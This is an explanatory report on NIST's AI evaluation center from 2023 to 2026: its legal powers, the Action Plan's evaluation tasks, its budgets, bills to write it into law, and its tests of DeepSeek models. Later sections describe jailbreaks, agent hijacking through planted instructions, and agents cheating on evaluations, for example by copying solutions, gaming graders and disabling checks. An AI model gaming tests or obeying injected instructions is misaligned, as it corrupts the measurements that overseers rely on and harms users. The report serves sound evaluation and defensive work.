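# NIST and the building of a US system for evaluating AI, July 2025 to December 2026

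## NIST, AI evaluations and the federal testing center before July 2025

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement laboratory of the US Department of Commerce. Since 2023 it has housed a unit that tests AI models. The unit was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The US government has used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, regardless of capability, since September 2026. This report calls the unit "the Center" throughout.

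In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which gave NIST and the Center a large part in building a national system for evaluating AI. An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how secure it is. By then NIST had long-standing legal powers, and the Center had been dealing with AI companies for about a year.

### What NIST can and cannot do

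Congress created NIST in 1901 and gave it its present name in 1988. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* gives NIST custody of the national standards of measurement and directs it to help industry develop measurement methods. A typical product is the Standard Reference Material, a sample with certified properties that, according to NIST, laboratories use to calibrate their instruments. If a laboratory's measurement doesn't match the certified value, the laboratory knows that something in its method is wrong. The closest equivalent in AI is a reference test, in which every model is tested on the same data from a neutral party. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes one that NIST announced in July 2026, which grades models on data only NIST supplies.

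NIST's specific mandate for AI comes from a section of the U.S. Code enacted in January 2021, which directs it to advance standards and guidelines for AI. The section also allows NIST to support work on benchmarks, produce datasets, set up testbeds where researchers can look for the conditions that make a system fail, and sign research agreements with outside bodies. It uses the word "voluntary" repeatedly, and nothing in it requires a company to hand over a model or lets NIST delay a release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as of June 2025 Congress had enacted no law giving an agency broad regulatory authority over AI.

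President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law about industry's duties in national defense, to compel some disclosure from AI developers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) records that developers of the most powerful systems had to tell the department about their plans to train such models, their large computing clusters and the results of their own safety tests. They did not have to submit models for testing, and the power to require the reports did not belong to NIST. President Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office in January 2025.

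NIST's staff have tended to present its lack of power to compel companies as an advantage. Elham Tabassi, who led much of its AI work, argued in Nextgov/FCW's *How NIST is helping to guide the government conversation on AI* (2023) that being non-regulatory helps the agency build trust with industry, and that voluntary guidance is easier to revise as the technology changes. This is a reasonable argument for a measurement laboratory, which needs companies to share data and expertise. It is weaker for testing dangerous capabilities, because under a voluntary system a company can withhold a model or decide how long testers have with it.

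### How evaluators test an AI system

The simplest evaluation is an automated benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Even on multiple-choice questions, a model's score depends partly on the tools testers give it. In autumn 2024 the Center tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on multiple-choice questions about biology research. The model did about as well as the comparison models and, on most question sets, significantly worse than human experts, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. When the testers gave it access to bioinformatics software, its scores rose, sometimes above the experts'.

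In an agent test, the model carries out a task in a virtual environment, using software tools until it finishes or runs out of steps. One set of tasks asked the agent to make a machine-learning model better or faster, on a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% matched the best human result. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%, and the best comparison model averaged 48%.

Agent scores are sensitive to testing conditions, though. A month later the Center tested OpenAI's o1 on tasks it described in the same words. The comparison models included the upgraded Sonnet, but this time the best of them averaged 49%. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* does not explain the drop; a change in the tasks or in the software around the model could account for it. The version of o1 that the Center received also often failed at calling tools and formatting its output, so the testers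 adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. NIST warned that a version better suited to tool use might have scored higher.

In red teaming, experts play the attacker and look for inputs, known as jailbreaks, that get a model to answer requests its developer meant it to refuse. The Center tried publicly available jailbreaks on the upgraded Sonnet and in most cases got past the built-in safeguards. NIST added that this could not show how risky the model was, because a developer may have other protections against misuse.

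Unlike these methods, a human uplift study includes people who are trying to do the dangerous task. It measures how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public example in biology, a randomized trial. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading chatbots of the day, with the companies' biology safety filters switched off.

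Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect, so this result does not rule out uplift. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably, but a very large effect is unlikely. Models of that generation already beat experts on some written biology tests, so anyone relying on a benchmark alone would have expected more danger than the trial found. The trial was slow, however, and its results came out in February 2026, half a year after the last session, and concern the models of mid-2025.

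*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Center, defines monitoring after release as any measurement of a system that is in at least partial working operation. Collecting reports that a chatbot flatters its users, and using them to improve the next round of tests, would count. Tests before release cannot replace this monitoring because they mostly take place in controlled settings, the same input can produce different outputs, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently outside tests. The report grew out of three workshops in April and May 2025, which drew about 200 outside experts as well as staff from at least ten federal agencies.

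### The AI Safety Institute, 2023 to early 2025

The Center began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Biden administration's response to fast progress in AI. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute on November 1, 2023, at a summit on AI safety in the United Kingdom, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. According to *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), it would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could test emerging risks and "known impacts". It would pay particular attention to the most advanced systems, now usually called frontier models.

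The day after the announcement, NIST (2023) invited any organization with relevant skills to apply to join a consortium. Those it accepted would sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the contract under which a federal laboratory works with an outside body. Members were to contribute expertise, models, data or computing infrastructure, or to host researchers and workshops. The consortium opened in February 2024 with more than 200 members and had about 280 by that October. NIST's membership list includes AI developers such as Anthropic and Amazon, as well as Boeing, Carnegie Mellon University, a banking lobby, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior. Membership let an organization take part in joint research but did not give the Center access to unreleased models.

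The Center needed separate agreements for that, and it signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on August 29, 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a memorandum of understanding that set up access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. The Center and each company would also jointly study how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The Center, working with its British counterpart, would suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that such memorandums are not legally binding. The Center also signed one with Elon Musk's company xAI under Biden, but it became public only in March 2025.

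The first tests under the agreements, on the upgraded Sonnet and o1, were joint exercises with the British institute. For o1, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, one fewer than the best comparison model, and o1 solved 18. NIST cautioned that small differences might be noise and called the findings preliminary because time and resources had been limited.

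The companies saw the results before release, and the public saw a summary later (four weeks after release, in Sonnet's case). The Center's role was advisory, and developers decided what to do about its findings.

The Center's standing within government was rising in October 2024, when a national security memorandum made it the hub for federal testing of advanced models. After the administration changed, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Axios (2025) reported that the Center's staff had not been invited. The Center's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left that month. Reports also spread that NIST would dismiss up to 500 probationary employees. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, pointed out that most of the Center's staff were still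 on probation because the unit was so new.

The Center avoided most of the feared cuts. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees in early March, none of them technical staff. Axios credited the Center's survival to pressure from Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's expertise. But in March NIST also sent consortium members a revised agreement that, according to Biometric Update, removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives.

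### The June 2025 renaming

As late as May 29, 2025, the plan was to keep "safety" in the institute's new name, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, which also described a draft press release that left the unit's responsibilities largely unchanged. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that "censorship and regulations" had for too long been used under the guise of national security, and that the Center would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping commercial systems secure.

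The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made the Center the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research, and listed six duties:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to write voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security
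- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones, and the state of international competition
- look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways to take control or trigger covert behavior)
- coordinate with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on methods and tests
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation, and work for American dominance of international AI standards

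The second duty came with an instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Such as" leaves the list open, but the emphasis is much narrower than in 2023. The list no longer includes authenticating AI-generated content or the "known impacts" of AI on society. It also omits how well a model can do software and AI development, which the Center had measured only months before and which bears on whether AI could speed up its own improvement. The word "demonstrable" favors harms that a tester can show with a current model, and in mid-2025 the possibility that AI systems might act outside human control was harder to demonstrate than help with a cyberattack.

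The Center stayed inside NIST, still depended on voluntary agreements, and still tested models for severe risks. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called the change a continuation of the institute's "core mission" under a new name and urged lawmakers to give the Center enough resources and authority.

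In an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, Paulo Carvao (2025) wrote the next day that the commitment to standards had survived but the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". A month later, Carvao went further and wrote that the renaming marked a turn from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Carson was describing what the Center's testers would do and Carvao was describing the purpose of the testing. The list of duties supports both. Carvao's reading fits the two of the six duties that concern rival countries' AI and a third that concerns foreign regulation. The practical question for frontier models was whether companies would keep submitting them, and at least one did. Anthropic reported that the Center tested several versions of its jailbreak defenses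 before the release of Claude Opus 4 and of Claude Opus 4.1, the second of which came out two months after the renaming. In November 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still listed the six duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

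## July 2025: what the AI Action Plan asked NIST to do

On July 23, 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick renamed the Center, the White House set out its AI policy in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a 28-page document with three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international affairs. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the work on the plan and is responsible for overseeing how agencies carry it out. NIST (2026) counted over 90 recommended actions in the plan, more than 25 of which mention NIST by name.

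Many of those 25 have little to do with building an evaluation system. The White House wanted NIST to help write security standards for data centers, for example, and to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. It also wanted the Center to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The main requests about evaluation are in two sections, one on building an "AI evaluations ecosystem", in the part on innovation, and one on the national security risks of frontier models, in the part on international affairs.

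### The five evaluation actions

AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, keeps a copy of the plan under the title *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The evaluation section begins with its rationale, which is that rigorous tests can help measure how reliable AI is in regulated industries, and that regulators should in time explore using them when they apply existing law to AI. The section then lists five actions without defining success for any of them, though the wording of each implies a definition.

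| Action | Who is responsible | What would count as delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Publish guidelines and resources so that federal agencies can evaluate AI systems themselves, for their own missions and for compliance with existing law | NIST, including the Center | A published guide, with usable tools or data, that takes an agency from its own question to a test of its own system and covers legal compliance |
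| Support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models | NIST, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and other science agencies | New published methods that outside evaluators adopt |
| Hold meetings at least twice a year on how to build evaluations | The Center | Two meetings a year under the Center's auspices, with both agencies and researchers taking part |
| Invest in testbeds for trying out AI systems in secure, real-world settings | The Department of Energy and NSF | Working testbeds in several industries, open to outside teams |
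| Convene the NIST AI Consortium to establish new measurement science | The Department of Commerce | Techniques or metrics from members' joint work that different organizations can use |

The guidelines are meant to help agencies test whether AI systems do the agency's work well and whether they comply with the law, and these tasks call for different kinds of help. An agency that wants a chatbot to answer questions about benefits needs to know how often it gets the agency's own rules wrong, which a public benchmark doesn't measure. The agency also needs to know whether the chatbot complies with privacy and discrimination law, which is a question for lawyers as much as for testers. A general guide for professional evaluators would therefore only partly meet the request. In March 2026 NIST listed a draft guide to automated evaluations under this action, although the goal on the same slide was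 to develop guidelines for frontier developers and advance measurement science. Agencies may not use even a good guide, because the evaluation section gives no role to the Office of Management and Budget, which could instruct them to run evaluations.

Supporting the science of measurement is the vaguest of the tasks. Almost any research grant could count as support, and because several agencies share the lead, no single agency is answerable for the result. A stricter standard is whether the work fixes known weaknesses. When the Center tested models in 2024, it could not always tell whether a difference between two scores was real or just noise. Evaluators also lacked good evidence of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it does. The biology trial described earlier shows why this matters, since written tests had suggested more danger than the laboratory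 results did.

The request for meetings is the only one that specifies a number, and by July 2026 the Center should have held at least two. NIST has read the request loosely. In its March 2026 presentation, it listed under this action a series of public webinars by its Information Technology Laboratory, a separate part of NIST from the Center. The March webinar, on international AI standards, drew over 1,700 registrations. Webinars that tell the public about NIST's work are useful, but they are a poor substitute for meetings where agencies and researchers share what they know about building tests.

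NIST has no named role in the testbeds. The action is to "invest", so it is delivered when the Department of Energy and NSF have spent money and a testbed has opened as a result. Under NIST's own statute, researchers use testbeds to look for the conditions that make a system fail. The White House mainly wanted places where researchers could prototype new systems and bring them to market, in fields such as agriculture, transportation and healthcare delivery. A testbed could do that without producing an evaluation that anyone else can use.

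As for the Consortium, it already existed, so simply calling its members together would prove little. The White House asked for "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics", which means joint research with a usable result. Comments from members on NIST's drafts would fall short of that. (The White House already left "Safety" out of the Consortium's name, ten months before NIST officially did.)

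### The separate task of testing frontier models

The plan's request to test frontier models comes after several sections on export controls. The White House reasoned that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It added that because American models lead the world, foreign adversaries will probably soon have models that pose similar dangers.

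It recommended four actions:

- The Center should lead evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyber risks.
- The Center should also assess adversaries' AI systems for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence.
- Federal agencies, including NIST and the Center, should give priority to recruiting leading AI researchers.
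- The Center, national security agencies and research institutions should build a set of national security evaluations and keep it up to date.

The first two largely repeat what Lutnick had told the Center to do in June. To deliver the first, the Center would have to test the leading models of every major American developer in each of the named risk areas, early enough for someone to act on the results. But the plan doesn't specify whether the testing should take place before release or what happens if the Center finds a danger.

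Unlike the guidelines for agencies, this work is meant to test whether an AI system does a useful job well enough. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House called slow adoption the main bottleneck to getting the full benefit of AI, and blamed it partly on distrust and poor understanding of the technology. Evaluation helps because an agency that can test a product can buy it with more confidence or reject it for good reasons.

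A national security test measures whether an AI system could do something harmful, such as help an amateur make a pathogen, so a high score means greater risk. The results go first to the developer, which can strengthen its safeguards, and to security officials. Some results may be too sensitive to publish. Access also differs, since an agency can test a product it has bought, but outsiders need the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model.

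National security testing and guidance for agencies both need sound benchmarks and realistic test environments, so progress in measurement science helps both. But an excellent guide for agencies can still be no help in testing an unreleased model for biological risk. NIST plans the two separately, and in its March 2026 presentation it put the national security tests under research and testing and the agency guidance under guidelines and standards. The Center leads a taskforce for the national security tests, and its members include the defense, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

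The testing section does not mention the risk that AI systems might act outside human control. The most closely related part of the plan is a research program on how AI systems work internally, how to control them and how to make them withstand attacks. The White House assigned the program to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, in collaboration with the Center and NSF, and justified it mainly on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense. Such research could eventually produce tests for loss of control, but the White House did not ask the Center to run any.

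### Legal force, deadlines and funds

The plan lists all its actions under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". In the introduction, which Chiang reproduces, three senior officials say the plan's objective is "to articulate policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver". AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* notes that the plan is not an executive order, although an order of January 2025 required officials to produce a plan within 180 days.

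The plan therefore gave NIST no new powers and put no new duties on AI companies. It relies on the president's authority over federal agencies. The president can dismiss the secretary of the department NIST belongs to, and OSTP can ask about progress on each action. NIST's existing statute already allowed most of this work.

The evaluation section sets no deadlines or funding amounts, and the only schedule it gives is for the twice-yearly meetings. The White House could have been firmer by using an executive order, which binds agencies. It released three on the same day as the plan. According to the House Science Committee's summary, they covered political neutrality in the language models that agencies buy, exports of American AI, and permits for data centers. The summary mentions evaluations once, as something a developer may disclose to show that its model is neutral.

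### The Center's money and staff

When the plan came out, the administration was asking Congress to cut NIST's fiscal year 2026 budget by $325 million. The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that a House panel rejected the cut and proposed an increase of nearly $123 million. Congress eventually gave NIST $1.85 billion, up from $1.16 billion. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that $663 million of the total was for specific projects that members of Congress had picked. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programs fell from $857 million to $844 million.

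The statement that accompanied the spending bill provided "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to" $10 million for the Center, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to* (2026), put the Center's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The trade association SIIA, in a statement published by the Office of Senator Todd Young, said the British institute had ten times the Center's funding and staff.

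For fiscal 2027 the administration proposed to more than double the Center's budget while cutting NIST's by more than half, to $854 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts the Center's proposed budget at $27 million. Gates and Szakal, both NIST officials, put it at $28 million, up from $11 million. The difference is about the size of a routine adjustment that the committee lists separately.

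The request cited the Action Plan and included 34 new positions for AI work. About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats. Another $5 million would go to research, to publishing evaluations of frontier models and to "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Neither the committee nor NIST's budget office mentions guidelines for agencies when describing the increase. Going by these descriptions, the new money was mostly for testing frontier and foreign models, and NIST would have to pay for any help to agencies from the rest of its AI budget.

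In April 2026 a group of House members asked for "full resourcing" of NIST's AI work in the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The House's draft budget for 2027 would cut NIST's total funding to $1.3 billion, a smaller cut than the administration wanted, but would give the laboratory programs $725 million, slightly less than the administration requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing its funding bills on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year, so the increase remained a proposal.

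Funding was only part of the staffing problem. In July 2025 the White House told agencies to prioritize recruiting talented AI researchers, and in March 2026 NIST asked its outside advisory committee how it could recruit them faster. By November the Center had lost staff, according to ABC News, and had no permanent director.

### Attempts to write the Center into law

The executive branch created the Center, and FedScoop noted in June 2026 that it still lacked formal authorization. Because it has no statute, Lutnick could rename it and change its priorities with a press statement, and a future secretary could close it in much the same way. A statute would give it a fixed purpose and usually a recommended funding level, though Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

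Committees in both chambers had approved bills along these lines in 2024, but neither became law. The House Science Committee passed the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have authorized a similar center, and the Senate Commerce Committee passed a version of the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote, according to MeriTalk. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced the Senate bill in February 2026. It would authorize the Center to promote voluntary standards and would create testbeds with the national laboratories (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026).

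Representative Ted Lieu's bill of April 2026, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would authorize $10 million for the Center for 2027, no more than it already had. It would put the Consortium into law as well, and let staff and outsiders report breaches of scientific integrity anonymously. All of these provisions would lapse after six years. The Center would have no regulatory power and could not require companies to share data, and no federal, state or local agency could use what a company had shared to regulate that company. These limits would make companies more willing to cooperate, but the ban on regulatory use would apply even if the Center learned of a danger from that information.

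Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, made two more proposals in June. A discussion draft with the Democrat Lori Trahan would authorize $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, but would also override many state AI laws, which makes it much more contentious. His narrower bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would authorize $20 million a year through 2032 and rename the unit the Center for AI Security and Innovation. PolicyRisk's *HR 9363* notes that the section on the Center would expire five years after enactment, so if the bill had passed in 2026, the authority would have run out before the last year of funding.

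The House Science Committee approved the narrower bill unanimously on June 25. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the bill's $20 million "insufficient" for all the Center's duties. He offered one amendment to raise the amount to $100 million and another to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the Center could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right figures. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill's progress.

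Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, agreed that the Center would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). The administration and members of both parties wanted a larger Center, and no one opposed the measure in the committee vote. But CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported in September that AI legislation had stalled and that some House Democrats were asking the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers passed safeguards.

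### Early reactions

The evaluation section was among the less controversial parts of the plan. Bullock (2025) included both it and the testing of frontier models in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. He described the science of evaluating AI as still at an early stage and thought the White House had found "a few promising ways" to support it. In his *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*, Obernolte, who had co-led a House task force on AI, welcomed the Center's role in standards and frontier testing as consistent with the task force's report.

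Andrews reports in *White House unveils AI Action Plan* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised the administration for keeping NIST and the Center involved in setting standards.

Critics mostly objected to other parts of the plan. In a statement that Andrews quotes, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, praised the plan's support for evaluations but called the plan "unbalanced" because it tried to limit state regulation and police the truthfulness of AI models. He also saw no reason to weaken NIST's risk framework by deleting "some of the real risks that AI poses". This objection does bear on evaluation, because organizations use the framework to decide which risks to look for and are less likely to test for one it leaves out.

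The doubts about the evaluation section itself were about how much it would achieve. Bullock wrote that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did. Peter Stockburger, a lawyer at Dentons, thought better federal guidance on evaluation could help companies use AI responsibly, but he too expected much of the plan's effect to depend on how agencies implemented it.

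## September 2025 to August 2026: how the Center tests models, from its published reports

The Action Plan asked the Center to assess rival countries' AI systems, and the Center has described its testing methods most fully in the reports that followed. These reports cover open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so the Center could test most of them without the developer's help. The reports use the Center's name at the time, CAISI.

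### The DeepSeek comparison

The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the technology industry in January 2025 with R1, a capable free model that had cost little to train. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on September 30, 2025, compares R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The Center used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it built with universities and other agencies. Thirteen measured performance, and the rest covered matters such as security and political censorship.

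CAISI's December 2025 report on another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, included the older models' scores on eight of the performance benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. Of the four models, only V3.1 and gpt-oss are open-weight.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss | GPT-5 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 36.7 | 42.2 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
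| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 40.0 | 49.5 | 73.5 | 46.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 54.8 | 42.6 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.0 | 85.5 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in several languages) | 82.2 | 77.7 | 87.7 | 83.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 79.3 | 71.2 | 86.9 | 78.8 |
| SMT 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 86.2 | 82.3 | 91.8 | 82.2 |
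| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 77.6 | 72.9 | 91.9 | 66.7 |

NIST said in its summary that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than V3.1 in software engineering and cybersecurity. The best American model solved 22% more tasks on SWE-bench Verified and 84% more on Cybench. These percentages are relative to the number of tasks V3.1 solved. The models performed almost equally well on general knowledge.

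Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That fairly describes GPT-5's lead in hacking, but DeepSeek V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks and beat gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, on six.

NIST also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini. The figure is for the whole cost of finishing a task, including retries and tool use, as Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, explains, so a model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it takes many attempts. NIST's headline, that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable" American ones, rests on this one pairing. (MeriTalk turned the figure round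 and reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more. The actual difference in that direction is more like 50%.)

### "12 times more likely" to follow an attacker

The most quoted number in the report concerns agent hijacking. An agent that handles someone's email has to read messages from strangers, and one of those messages may contain an instruction such as "forward the user's password to this address". If the agent follows it, the attacker has hijacked the agent without access to the user's computer.

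To test for this, evaluators build a fake workplace, give the agent an ordinary job and plant the attacker's instruction in the data it will read. The Center used AgentDojo, a free test framework from ETH Zurich, for its early experiments. According to CAISI's account of the method, AgentDojo simulates four settings (an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and a bank), each with software tools the agent can use.

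According to NIST, agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed the planted instructions 12 times as often, on average, as the "U.S. frontier models" in the comparison. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away login details.

The figure is therefore genuine, but NIST's announcement doesn't give the two rates behind it or say which of the four American models count as "frontier". The ratio alone can mislead, because "12 times" could mean 6% against 0.5% or 60% against 5%. Press accounts of the full report give some rates for single tasks. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for American models, or about nine times as often. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 wrote phishing emails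 in 48% of attempts and the leading American model in none, so no ratio can be calculated. Both accounts show a large difference in security, which matters more than the exact multiple of 12.

Jailbreaking produced an even wider gap. With a common technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the American reference models answered 8%.

### Agents that cheat on tests

All of these scores are valid only if an agent that completes a task has done what the task was meant to test. In December 2025 Hamin and Edelman, writing for the Center, described a search of its old test logs for cases where an agent had not. They define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what the evaluators wanted a task to measure and how they built it, so that the model's success is no longer a valid measurement.

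Under this definition, a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule, and evaluators need not decide whether it did so knowingly. CAISI's *Background* explains that the concern is measurement, and a score is equally wrong whether the model misunderstood the task or ignored its intent.

Hamin and Edelman divide cheating into two kinds. In "solution contamination", the agent gets hold of the answer. GPT-5 searched online for write-ups of Cybench puzzles and copied the secret text string that counts as a solution. In "grader gaming", the agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. One CVE-Bench task asked agents to use a particular software flaw to make a server stop responding. GPT-4o instead overwhelmed the server with an endless stream of random data, and the scorer, which checked only whether the server was down, counted this as a success. When OpenAI's o4-mini had to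 fix a bug that made an internal check fail, it disabled the check instead.

The Center could not read all the logs by hand, so it had several AI models review them independently and combined their verdicts. At first it deliberately had these reviewers flag too much, such as every internet search, and then refined the instructions wherever the reviewers disagreed or people found false alarms. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the reviewers were more reliable when they had the intended solution for comparison. People confirmed every successful case the Center reported, but the reviewers may have missed others, so the rates are lower bounds.

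On Cybench, agents solved the task by cheating in 0.3% of logs. On SWE-bench Verified, they looked up the fix in 0.1% of logs and gamed the tests in 0.2%. On the Center's private version of CVE-Bench, the rate of successful cheating was 4.8%. According to CAISI's examples, failed attempts to cheat were far more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench puzzle, but none succeeded.

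The effect of cheating on a score depends on the share of tasks involved. The reviewers found that o4-mini passed five of 498 SWE-bench tasks by gaming the tests, which added one percentage point to its score. The logs covered only 15 CVE-Bench tasks, and several models found the same loopholes. Cheating on one of those 15 tasks can raise a model's score by up to seven points, enough to reverse a close ranking. Cheating also puts models that do the tasks as the evaluators intended at a disadvantage.

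Every model that the Center found to have cheated successfully was American, so if the same runs fed into the DeepSeek comparison, cheating inflated the American models' scores. But it is unlikely to explain much of the result. On CVE-Bench, Opus 4 led V3.1 by 30 points, and cheating would account for that lead only if most of the cheating cases in the logs were Opus 4's.

The Center changed its tests in response. It now runs coding tests offline, and in cyber tests it lets agents install software but visit only approved sites. It also rewrote unclear instructions, adding a rule to the CVE-Bench prompt that crashing the server by other means counts as a failure. During this work, the Center found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, so its scores had not been strictly comparable with theirs. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts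 from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a later joint paper on reviewing logs, to which the Center contributed along with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and other evaluators. UK AISI and a partner, Meridian Labs, have released Inspect Scout, a free tool for reviewing logs.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

In April 2026 the Center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). To convert test scores into months, the Center adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses one set of exam answers to estimate both each student's ability and each question's difficulty. The Center treated AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

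Each model has one number for ability, θ, and each task has one for difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

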